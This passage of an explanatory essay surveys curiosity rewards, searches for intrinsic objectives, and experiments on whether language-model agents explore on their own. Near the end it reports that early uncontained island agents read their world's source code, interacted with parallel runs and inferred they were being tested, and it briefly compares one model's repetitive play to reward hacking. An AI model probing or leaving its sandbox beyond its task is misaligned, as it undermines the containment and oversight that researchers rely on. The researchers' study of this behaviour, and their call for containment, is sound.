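Their proof uses a lamp whose probability of changing, $\theta$, is unknown but lies below one half. If the agent's initial beliefs about it are $p(\theta)$, a particular sequence of $n$ observations with $k$ changes has probability

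$$\frac12\int\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-1-k}\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives powers of $\theta$ up to $\theta^{n-1}$, so the result depends on the initial beliefs only through the averages of these powers. Two different sets of beliefs can agree on all of these averages. A perfect predictor then makes the same predictions about $n$ observations in both cases, and any reward based on those predictions has the same expected value. But calculating information gain requires subtracting the irreducible noise from the surprisal, and the expected noise can still differ between the two cases.

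The smallest version has only two observations. Lamp A changes with probability 0.25. Lamp B is equally likely to be one of two kinds, which change with probability 0.1 and 0.4, so its average is also 0.25. The expected surprisal is 0.81 bits for both lamps. All of lamp A's is noise, but about 0.09 bits of lamp B's is information about which kind it is. A longer sequence would be enough to distinguish these two lamps, but for any finite length there is another pair that it can't distinguish.

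If the reward ignores the observations just after $s_t$ and uses only those from much later, the lamp's present state helps predict them only through what it reveals about $\theta$. Elmoznino and colleagues show that such a reward approaches information gain as both the gap between $s_t$ and those observations and the length of the episode grow without limit, provided the environment's earlier states eventually stop affecting its later ones. They also prove that any reward built from this kind of comparison needs an ever-growing gap to approach information gain. This is impractical because sequence models are poor at predicting across long stretches that they haven't observed.

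### When each trial stands alone

The middle term vanishes if the outcome of an action depends on $\theta$ and the action but not on the current state. Choosing trials in this setting is called Bayesian experimental design. A chemist who takes a fresh sample from the same batch for every test is roughly in this position. If the chemist kept heating the same sample, each result would also depend on how earlier heating had changed it.

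In this setting, the expected value of $r^{\text{sum}}$ is never more than the information gain and approaches it as the episode gets longer. In general, a sequence model can't supply Schmidhuber's learning-progress reward, because that requires a second prediction of the observation from a model that has already learned from it. But when trials don't affect one another, $\rho$ can provide this prediction by giving the probability of the same outcome if the agent repeated the action. The expected value of the resulting reward is never less than the information gain.

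For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. The first toss provides 0.53 bits of information about which kind it is. The learning-progress reward for that toss is 0.71 bits, while $r^{\text{sum}}$ averages 0.32 bits if the agent tosses the coin only once more. With more tosses, $r^{\text{sum}}$ for the first toss rises towards 0.53. The learning-progress reward becomes accurate only for later tosses, when there is little left to learn.

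Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments of this kind. In the first, the agent explored a hidden landscape by measuring its height at chosen points. The landscape was divided into a checkerboard. Half the tiles gave almost exact readings, while on the others the variance of the noise was five times that of the landscape, so the agent had to avoid wasting measurements there. A policy rewarded for surprisal went to the noisy tiles, and its measurements were less useful for predicting the rest of the landscape than measurements at random points. They became less useful during training even as the policy's reward rose. Policies trained on $r^{\text{sum}}$ or learning progress did as well as one trained directly on the final test.

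The second environment was Mastermind, in which the agent has eight guesses to gather information about a secret code. The code has seven positions and six possible colours, which allows 279,936 combinations. After each guess, the agent learns how many positions are right and how many colours match. All the rewards worked about equally well, as expected without noise. The experimenters then picked one colour in each game and replaced it with random colours before calculating the feedback. With surprisal as the reward, the agent did worse than random guessing, but it still did well with $r^{\text{sum}}$ or learning progress.

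In Alchemy, the agent combined stones with potions to discover how each potion transforms each stone. There were 108 kinds of stone and six potions, and the agent could see only five transformations per episode. Without noise, surprisal and $r^{\text{sum}}$ both did well, and learning progress came next. When the experimenters made one kind of stone produce random results, surprisal again did worse than random choice and $r^{\text{sum}}$ did best.

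These results show that a frozen network can supply a curiosity reward that trains another network to explore well. But every environment met the special condition, and each frozen network had trained on environments of the same type. The experiments don't show how much the carry-over term would hurt in an environment with a changing state, or whether a general-purpose language model could replace the sequence model.

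### What the theorem rules out

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward of this type is *exact* in every environment that actions can change, but they still recommend $r^{\text{sum}}$ as the best practical approximation. This result is narrower than the summary by Amayuelas and colleagues, who write that the method works only when actions don't change the environment. A reward can be useful without being exact, as prediction error was in most Atari games. For the lamps in the proof, the unavoidable error also shrinks as the reward uses more observations, because the powers of $\theta$ can approximate the noise term ever more closely.

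The theorem also covers only what can be calculated from $\rho$'s output probabilities, and the network's internal activity may contain more information. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest reading or altering "task vectors", patterns of activity that seem to represent which task or environment the model is dealing with. If such a pattern recorded how uncertain the model was about $\theta$, a curiosity reward could use it to distinguish lamp A from lamp B before a single change, but nobody has yet built such a reward.

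An agent can also get around the theorem by writing down its hypotheses. If it lists possible environments and gives each a probability, it can calculate information gain directly from the standard formula. In the protein worlds, models with frozen weights did the harder part of that calculation, updating the probabilities. This method works only if at least one listed hypothesis is close to the truth and each makes definite predictions. Both conditions are much harder to meet in open-ended research than in a world with eight proteins.

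Updating the weights avoids the restriction to output probabilities, since a developer can retrain the model on an observation and measure the improvement. But that measures learning progress, which isn't the same as information gain either, as the coin example showed. So the theorem counts against one way of calculating the reward that takes little compute, but it gives little reason to prefer a model with changing weights.

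In practice, assuming that $\rho$ is a perfect Bayesian predictor may cause more trouble than the theorem does. Ozelim and Zenil's results suggest that general language models are far from perfect Bayesian predictors, at least when they answer without much reasoning. Some errors cancel in $r^{\text{sum}}$, because it compares two predictions from the same model. But $\rho$ trains on random behaviour, and a curious policy will lead it into situations that random behaviour rarely reaches, where its predictions may be worst. Training $\rho$ and the policy together might help, but the reward would then keep changing while the policy learned from it.

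### How long the learning lasts

The fourth commitment, keeping what was learned, is harder for a frozen model to meet. A context window has a fixed size, so an agent that runs long enough has to drop its early observations. Elmoznino and colleagues note that in-context learning also slows as the context grows, with each addition improving predictions less. Their method doesn't deal with either problem, because every episode is short and starts from an empty history. They also calculate the reward only after an episode ends, which wouldn't suit an agent with one long life.

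Written notes can outlast a context and help a model keep its beliefs consistent. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations. Usually, in more than half of the cases, the answers contradicted each other so badly that a bettor could have made a certain profit from them. When a model gave all its answers in one conversation, the rate fell to about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues recommend that an AI scientist carry an explicit record of its beliefs from one conversation to the next.

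The difficulty is using the notes later. Reflexion usually kept only one to three reflections so that they would fit in the context. Voyager's library can grow indefinitely, but the agent retrieves only the five skills that seem most relevant to its current task. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a memory-based system could meet their commitments, but they suspect that lasting learning on a large scale may need weight updates, because memory can affect the model only through a limited context. Weight updates can damage earlier learning, though. SEAL got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones, whereas adding a file leaves the existing files unchanged.

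Notes probably suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. One line can record which way the coin in box L lands, but what a radiologist learns from ten thousand X-rays is much harder to write down. An agent could save all the images, but it couldn't fit them into its context each time it read a new X-ray.

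## Can a search find the objective?

Elmoznino and colleagues got their predictions from a frozen network, but they still wrote the formula that turned those predictions into a curiosity reward. Animals are curious without anyone having written a formula for them. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats preferred exploring unfamiliar places to eating, and even crossed electrified grids to reach them, while monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Most of the evidence suggests that evolution built in this urge to explore, and that animals don't just learn to like exploring because it leads to food. A liking learned that way fades once food stops following, but the urge to explore doesn't. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food.

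A computer search might do the same for machines. People would define success, and the search would look for a reward that leads agents to it. If the best reward it found favoured learning, the search would have discovered an objective of seeking to learn that nobody had specified.

### One lifetime, one number

This kind of search has two loops, which makes it a case of bilevel optimisation. In the version that Dupoux and colleagues propose, a set of numbers $\phi$ plays the part of an agent's genes. At birth, $\phi$ determines the agent's initial networks, $A_0$ for learning by observation and $B_0$ for learning by action, and the fixed controller $M$ that switches between them. The agent then lives in an environment, and its experience changes $A$ and $B$ but not $M$. After $K$ updates its life ends, and a fitness function $\mathcal L$ scores the whole life. The outer loop adjusts $\phi$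 in light of the score, and a new agent is born. In symbols, the search looks for

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathcal L(A_0{:}A_K,\;B_0{:}B_K)$$

$$\text{where}\quad A_0,B_0,M=\mathrm{Init}(\phi)\quad\text{and}\quad A_{i+1},B_{i+1}=\mathrm{Update}(M,A_i,B_i,\mathit{Env})$$

A low $\mathcal L$ means a successful life. When an agent dies, what it learned is lost and only $\phi$ carries over. People design the fitness function and the environments by hand, and the search has to find everything else, including any internal reward for learning. Dupoux and colleagues point out that AI already has an outer loop, in which researchers try out designs, publish the results and share their code.

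The trouble is the amount of experience the search would require. If it needs a million lifetimes, each as long as a child's first two years, it needs two million years of experience. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would take 2,000 years to produce that, and 10,000 of them in parallel would take about ten weeks. The outer loop would then have a million scores to learn from, roughly the number of photographs in ImageNet.

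The scores are also noisy, because some agents are lucky. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, agents with the same reward function ate an average of about 409 worms in a lifetime, with a standard deviation of about 14. The search would need about 1,500 lifetimes for each reward function to detect an average difference of one worm at twice its standard error.

Dupoux and colleagues also expect that none of the three parts will be able to start working without the others, because $A$ needs data from $B$'s actions, $B$ needs $A$'s descriptions of the scene, and $M$ needs reliable signals from both. They suggest beginning with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable, so that the three parts can evolve together.

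### When the best reward differs from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function an agent should have if the aim is to raise its fitness. With Jonathan Sorg, they later wrote the question as

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb E_{E}\,\mathbb E_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where $r$ is a candidate reward function, $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h$ is everything that happens to an agent that learns from $r$ in $E$, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. One of the candidates simply copies the fitness, so the best candidate can't do worse than the copy. The experiments tested whether it does better.

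In the first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contained food, but the agent had to eat it in the step after opening the box or the food escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. The experimenters tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed reward for every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. They averaged each function's fitness over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps, and repeated the search for several settings of the agent's learning algorithm. Even in this tiny world, the search took about 108 billion steps per setting.

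The best reward function gave the agent a large reward for eating and a smaller one for having just opened a box. In another version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still gave a higher reward for opening a box than for doing nothing, so the agent played with the boxes, learned its way around, and was ready when the food arrived. Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

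The second experiment had three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent couldn't see it from a distance. The reward was a weighted sum of a reward for eating and a term equal to $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Before weighting, repeating an action in the same place earned 0.5 after two steps and 0.95 after twenty.

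| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime. Its planning assumed that everything relevant was in view, so it kept expecting food where it had eaten before. The reward for taking neglected actions made the agent move from corridor to corridor, which made up for this flaw.

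To do that, it had to change the agent's behaviour permanently. Lidayan and colleagues' bonus for a multi-armed bandit could never change which policy was best, and in the corridors such a bonus would have left the agent stuck.

These experiments did find objectives that differed from the fitness they served. But in the corridor experiment, the experimenters chose the second reward because they expected persistent exploration to help, and the search only set its weight. That reward also measures how long the agent has been away from a corridor, not how much it learns there, so the agent returns even though its model of the world gets no better.

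### Learning a reward by gradient descent

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that reads an agent's whole history and outputs a reward at each step. Every agent starts with random weights and trains only on that reward. The outer loop adjusts the reward network so that agents earn more task reward over their lifetimes.

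To do this without trying thousands of alternatives, they used the fact that an agent's learning step is itself a calculation with the reward as one of its inputs. If $\eta$ stands for the reward network's weights and $\theta$ for the agent's, the direction in which to change $\eta$ is

$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb E\big[\,G^{\text{life}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\nabla_\eta\theta\,\big]$$

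Read from the right, the terms describe how a change in the reward network would have changed the agent's weights, how that would have made its action more or less likely, and how much task reward followed in the rest of its life ($G^{\text{life}}$). Tracing these effects through a whole lifetime is infeasible, because a lifetime can contain thousands of learning steps. Zheng and colleagues trace them through only a few steps and train another network to estimate the reward still to come. The outer loop can therefore adjust the reward network many times during one life, instead of only after a single score at the end.

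In one test, each agent had 200 episodes to find and use an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place throughout those episodes but moved for the next agent. The learned reward encouraged each agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to go straight back there every time. Two rewards written by people, a bonus for rarely visited places and the feature-prediction error of Pathak and colleagues, kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it.

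Another test had three objects whose values changed from one agent to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in their first few episodes and then return to whichever was better. Throughout, it discouraged them from touching B, which could never be worth more than C. An agent that maximised information gain would have tried B too, because its exact value was unknown.

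When the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred a few episodes before each swap. The agent's preference for that object weakened, and it adapted quickly.

RL², which trains a network to explore by changing its internal activity, did better than the learned reward as long as the controls stayed the same. When the experimenters reversed the controls, RL² did badly, but new agents could still learn what to do from the learned reward. The learned reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for agents that used a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a reward captures what to do, whereas a policy captures how to do it.

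Of all the searches, this one comes closest to finding a learning-seeking objective. The network received no formula for novelty or information, yet its reward led agents to seek information. Their curiosity lasted only as long as the information was useful, because a drive that outlasts its usefulness lowers the lifetime score. In the corridors, where the worms kept moving, the search favoured exploration that never stopped. So whether a search produces a lasting drive to explore depends heavily on the worlds people put into it.

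### Searching over programs

A reward network is hard to read and works only for agents whose observations have the format it was trained on. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) searches over short programs instead. Each program is a curiosity module that computes an extra reward at every step, and an agent learns from the adjusted reward in the usual way. The outer loop looks for the program that gives agents the highest total task reward over their lives. To save computation, it predicts each program's performance from its structure and tries the most promising programs first.

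The building blocks include neural networks, error functions, memory buffers and groups of networks that can be compared. Many of the curiosity rewards people have invented are short programs in such a language. Random network distillation, for example, needs little more than two networks and a measure of the distance between their outputs. Because the networks in a program learn during the agent's life, the same program can run on a robot with different sensors.

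According to a survey, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the search found algorithms similar to novelty search, and they worked across a much broader range of environments. This is some evidence that curiosity rewards are more than a fashion among researchers, since a search that selected only for task reward arrived at a similar idea. The evidence is weaker because the people who chose the building blocks knew the earlier curiosity rewards.

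The search produces an exploration bonus, which agents can use alongside a task reward or in place of one. The bonus is a program, so people can read it and work out what it rewards before giving it to an agent.

### Discovering how to learn

The most successful outer loop so far changed how agents learn but not their objective. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for an update rule, which determines how an agent changes its weights after an experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as the value function, which estimates future reward.

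Disco57, the rule discovered on Atari games, reached an average score of 13.86 on those games, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results. On the usual scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Disco57 beat every earlier human-written rule on this benchmark. It also worked on games not used in the search, including the survival game Crafter and the dungeon exploration game NetHack. A search over a more varied set of environments produced a stronger rule, Disco103.

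Agents that use the rule make predictions whose meaning nobody fixed in advance. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions were about large upcoming rewards and others were about how undecided the agent would be. A curiosity reward could use the predictions of indecision, but the rule uses them to raise the game score.

This result does bear on how much compute bilevel search needs. It shows that an outer loop can beat human designers on difficult benchmarks, and that what it finds can work in environments that weren't used in the search. If the same held for a drive to learn, researchers could search with small, fast agents and then give the result to a large model. Searching with large models would take far too long, because each would need its own pretraining run.

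### Language models as the outer loop

A language model can guide the search by proposing plausible candidates. In *Eureka* (2023), Jason Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a task for a simulated robot and the source code of its environment. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as programs, the experimenters trained an agent on each, and GPT-4 used the results to write better ones. On 83% of 29 tasks, its reward functions worked better than those of human experts. But people had set the tasks, such as spinning a pen, and none of the rewards was meant to make the robot seek to learn.

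Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve similarly uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program, keeping the versions that score well. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve found new learning algorithms for games with hidden information, which outperformed the best existing ones using unintuitive mechanisms. These are again learning rules, but the same method could rewrite a curiosity reward. Because the model's training text includes material on novelty, learning progress and information gain, the search might quickly find a better combination of known ideas, but it could also stay close to them.

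It is not yet clear which kind of outer loop works best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note "a severe lack of comparison" between the methods.

If researchers are AI's present outer loop, as Dupoux and colleagues suggest, then AI is taking over a growing part of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, explains that "led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models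 rated how far AI had automated them.

An outside assessment offers similar evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR cautions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

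These figures suggest that AI could soon run many more experiments on objectives than people have time for. They don't show how often Claude decides what a future model should be rewarded for. Finding a drive to learn also isn't a well-specified task, because researchers haven't agreed on how to score it.

### The fitness still comes from people

Every one of these searches had a measure of success that people chose.

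| Search | Fitness that people chose | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Food eaten in a lifetime | An objective, built from features that people chose |
| Zheng and colleagues | Task reward over a lifetime | An objective, stored in a network |
| *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* | Task reward over a lifetime | An exploration bonus, written as a program |
| Oh and colleagues | Score in many games | An update rule |
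| Ma and colleagues | Success at a robot task | An objective for that task |

A sceptic can say that the search has only moved the problem, because somebody still has to define success. If success means task reward, agents will be only as curious as is useful for the tasks. People could instead select agents for learning itself, for example by counting how many attempts each one needs to master an unfamiliar video game at the end of its life, but they would then have written a learning-seeking objective into the outer loop.

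That would still be progress, because testing what an agent has learned by the end of its life is much easier than writing a reward that correctly values every step. Counting worms required no insight into exploration, but it was enough to show that the reward for an agent in the corridors should give far more weight to neglected actions than to worms.

Evolution also selects by an outside measure, reproductive success, though neither animals nor anyone else chose it. People don't usually conclude from this that a monkey's interest in the view from a window is fake, so the need for an outside measure is a poor reason to deny that a drive discovered by a search is real. But there is good reason to doubt that a search would free machines from human choices, since people would choose both the measure and the environments.

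### Drives in the wrong world

A drive found by search is adapted to the worlds in which the search tested it, and it may work badly in others. The behaviour of the agent that played with boxes for 10,000 steps before any food appeared looks like foresight only because the food came. If the boxes had stayed empty, the same reward would have kept the agent opening them for nothing. Similarly, the reward tuned to a swap every 250 episodes would presumably disrupt an agent's behaviour in a world without swaps, and the reward that ended exploration at the first goal would keep an agent from finding a second, better one.

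Evolution has this problem too, as addiction shows. More varied environments should help, as they did for Disco103, because a drive that depends on the peculiarities of one environment will score badly in the others. But each added environment requires simulating more lifetimes.

A machine that values learning for its own sake has to keep seeking to learn even when learning doesn't raise its fitness. Monkeys, for example, will work for a look out of a window, which does nothing for their survival or reproduction. A drive that stopped whenever it stopped raising fitness would be the instrumental curiosity that ordinary rewards already produce. So the search would have to find a drive general enough to persist in situations where it doesn't raise fitness, and its designers couldn't use the fitness score to check what the drive does there. If the drive were a short program, they could read it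 and look for problems in advance, but they could test a reward network like Zheng and colleagues' only in the situations they thought of.

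## What current agents do when nobody tells them what to learn

If ordinary training is enough to produce a drive to learn, the drive should show when an agent has time, somewhere to explore and no task. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at MIT that created these conditions. Thirteen agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of a simulated island.

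### Thirty hours on an island

The island has platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The tallest platform, the Spire, is too high to reach with a simple jump. The agent gets a text description of where everything is, and it can walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. The island has no score, but the designers hid one rule for the agents to discover. Throwing the rock hard enough makes new cubes appear.

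The agents ran in Claude Code, a program that lets the model write files and run commands. Every hour, the experimenters' software restored the island to its original state and cleared the agent's context. The agent kept only its files, which included a diary, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written.

All thirteen agents found things to do. They stacked cubes, threw them at the ring as if it were a basketball hoop, and bowled at them with the rock. Eight reached the Spire, one in its second hour and another in its thirtieth. One agent lost the ring in the sea and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. Another drew a different figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents also rested, answering each automatic request to continue with a single full stop.

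Some of this activity resembled research. One agent noticed that a block thrown in mid-jump went unusually high, and guessed that the block inherits the thrower's velocity. If so, a block thrown on the way down should rise less than usual. The agent tried this, and the block did rise less. Six agents discovered the effect. The designers hadn't known about it, because a language model had added it while writing the simulator's code.

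Another agent thought it had learned to juggle two blocks and tried fifty rounds. Its program reported success after 2.4 seconds. The agent realised this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, and worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks before they left its reach. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. A different agent wrongly concluded that the ring flies farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics.

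### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything from all this by comparing them with thirteen newcomers whose memory files were blank. Each agent had one hour for each of four goals. Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage had to come from the notes. People who think learning requires weight changes would not count such an advantage as learning.

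| | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 (62%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Most towers by a single agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 | more than half |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, so an agent had to know about the rock to build more. On the fourth goal, building the tallest possible tower, the two groups did about equally well. An agent may be able to learn what that goal requires within the hour.

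The experimenters then deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes. Its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other goals didn't change. When they deleted the mid-air throw from another agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire instead of one. But it placed more objects there than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which is slower but more reliable.

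Deleting a note could also help. One agent had written that stacking blocks by placing them was unreliable and that it should throw them into position. With this false note deleted, it built taller towers. Another agent had written, under the label "verified", that jumping was useless for climbing, and told itself not to waste time on it. It never stood on a platform, although the other twelve agents learned to climb by jumping. An agent that follows learning progress can give up on a skill too early in the same way.

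These edits show that particular notes caused differences in performance. But each test used one selected agent's history, repeated five times, so the edits don't show how often notes help or harm.

### What the instructions contributed

Each agent had a file describing its character, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." To check whether such instructions explained the agents' behavior, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with the standing instructions cut to a note about the workspace. They found no clear difference in the range of activities.

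They also gave the file to agents running on other companies' models, five on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. These agents did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents arranged objects into patterns, and only one of the ten agents reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files. Each model ran in its own company's coding program, so the software may explain part of the difference. Among Anthropic's own models, a language-model judge scored Opus 4.7 about five times as high for play as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

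The curiosity file doesn't seem to have been necessary for varied activity, and it wasn't sufficient. These results are better evidence for a tendency in the model than a single run with the file would have been.

However, the runs without the file still included other hints. The blank knowledge file came with advice to record techniques, label untested ideas as hypotheses, and note what would confirm or refute them. Agents read this advice at the start of every hour, and it is close to an instruction to investigate. The comparison also covered only which activities the five agents recorded, not whether they had learned as much as the original thirteen.

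The agents also needed prompting to keep going. The model often ended its turn, and each time the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." In earlier trials, agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops, so the experimenters introduced the hourly resets. An agent with a strong drive to learn shouldn't need restarting every hour. But developers train these models to hand control back to a user, so a model may stop out of habit even when there is more it would investigate.

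It is also unclear whether the agents chose activities for what they would learn. One of the most inventive agents spent most of its last fifteen hours arranging the same twelve cubes in patterns, a new one each hour. It can't have learned much about the island that way. The hourly reset may have pushed it towards short projects by ruling out long ones. Cloos and colleagues call the behaviour play and identify four signs of it, all of which can be present when the agent learns nothing: made-up rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agents easily dropped or changed.

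By the standard of Amayuelas and colleagues, the island agents come close to meeting the fifth commitment, since they decided for themselves what to do. Their notes improved later performance, which at least resembles what the second and fourth require. The experiment provides only anecdotal evidence for the third, that an agent chooses what to do based on where it expects its predictions to improve. The juggler and the agent that threw blocks while falling seem to have acted for that reason, but the agent that made patterns probably didn't.

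The clearest sign of an unprompted search for information came from early runs that the experimenters hadn't properly contained. Some agents read the source code of their world. Others found parallel runs and began interacting with them, or worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing. Cloos and colleagues then sealed the agents off, and they recommend extra monitoring and containment for any agent with this much freedom.

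### Walking past the answer

One of the new agents discovered the rock trick during a task to build towers. It built two and concluded that it couldn't build more with twelve cubes. With time left, it looked around and fetched the rock. After putting the rock down, it noticed a new block in the list of objects. It guessed that the rock was responsible, threw it to check, and ended up with five towers.

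The agents that Engländer and colleagues tested often failed to follow up on surprises like this. In command-line tasks, they left many of the planted solutions unused, and in tasks involving everyday apps, they left nearly all of them unused. In a third set of tasks, made up of real bugs in software projects, they saw the solution in 53% to 98% of runs and used it in 6% to 17%.

Agents might ignore a planted answer because using it looks like cheating, rather than because they lack curiosity. If so, they should sometimes mention this in their written reasoning. A language model judged what two of the models wrote in the three turns after each time they saw the answer. It found no agent that suspected a trap, and agents said they preferred to solve the task themselves in fewer than 5% of cases on any set of tasks. On the software bugs, over 96% of the agents that left the solution alone never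 mentioned it.

Agents used the file in 37% of command-line runs when it was called "solution", and equally often when it was called "README", a kind of file they routinely open. If they had been avoiding the file because using it seemed like cheating, they should have used it more often under the innocent name. A message asking the agent to reflect when it saw the file raised the rate to 53%, and an explicit instruction to run the file raised it to 95%. The agents could use the solution but usually didn't stop to consider it.

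The 37% rate also overstates what agents do on their own, because the prompt in those runs included an instruction to investigate every file they discovered. With no instruction to explore, the rate was 23%.

There is a weaker sense in which fidelity does explain the results. Training may teach an agent to attend to what its job normally requires and to overlook everything else. In the app tasks, for example, an agent that had to send a phone message listed "solution" among the available apps and went straight on to the phone commands. Three further findings fit this explanation:

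- With a special tool for editing files, agents fixed more bugs but used the planted solution less. For one model, success rose from 47% to 51% while use of the solution fell from 17% to 11%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing before they have looked around.
- Longer reasoning, which made the same model use planted solutions more often on command-line tasks, made almost no difference on the app tasks.
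- A model that had trained only on app tasks solved 44% of them at the first attempt, compared with 35% for a version trained on more varied command-line tasks. Within ten attempts, the version with varied training did slightly better, and it was also more likely to have used the planted solution, by 42% to 27%.

The comparison of training data is a problem for the view that ordinary rewards will produce a drive to learn. It suggests that practice on a narrow set of tasks makes an agent better at those tasks and less likely to notice anything else, as one would expect if agents seek information only where doing so has helped them before. The researchers also tried three ways of teaching agents to react to surprises, such as removing a file halfway through a task and later restoring it, and none of them worked. But all three trained the model on examples of good behaviour rather than rewarding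 it for what it found out.

The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and several versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, all from 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026. The newcomer on the island used a newer model and had a file describing it as curious. Its success with the rock is therefore consistent with these results, but suggests that they may not apply to current agents.

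### Choosing what to practise

There is no standard for how much exploring is normal on an island. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a task that 175 people had already done. The player brews six potions, each with a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients that must be added in the right order. After a short practice, the player has 144 turns and chooses which potion to attempt on each one. The only feedback is whether the flask fills.

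The players then take a surprise test on all six recipes. The people got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so any effort to learn all six came largely from their own interest. Each of five models did the task 50 times. Developers trained one of them, Centaur, on the results of psychology experiments so that it would behave like a person.

| | Correct during free choice | Correct in the surprise test | Chose the same potion as on the last turn |
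|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

GPT-5's median score on the test was about 17%, which is what someone who knows one of the six recipes would score. So in a typical run, GPT-5 found one recipe and brewed that potion repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but usually kept attempting a potion whose recipe it never found. People tended to learn one recipe after another and then practice them in turn.

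Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system exploits a known way of earning its reward. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody offered the model a reward or asked it to learn. The prompt described a potion-making game, and GPT-5 made potions very reliably. But people had much the same information and still explored. If having a drive to learn means seeking to learn without being asked, this experiment is fairly direct evidence that several 2025 models had little of it.

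GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, which could have made it look less curious than it was. When the experimenters had it reason step by step, its test score rose only to 32%, and it repeated its choice on 98% of turns. A newer model, GPT-5.4, ran at a medium reasoning setting and did the task through a copy of the website the human players had used. It scored 18% in the test and often repeated the same wrong recipe.

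Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, learned all six recipes in nearly every run and switched between potions about as often as people did. Like GPT-5, it is a pretrained network with further training on top, so that general approach doesn't rule out broad exploration. The study can't show what caused the difference, because companies don't publish enough about their training. Gemini's runs were also more alike than people's were. No model's typical run matched any individual player as closely as the players matched each other.

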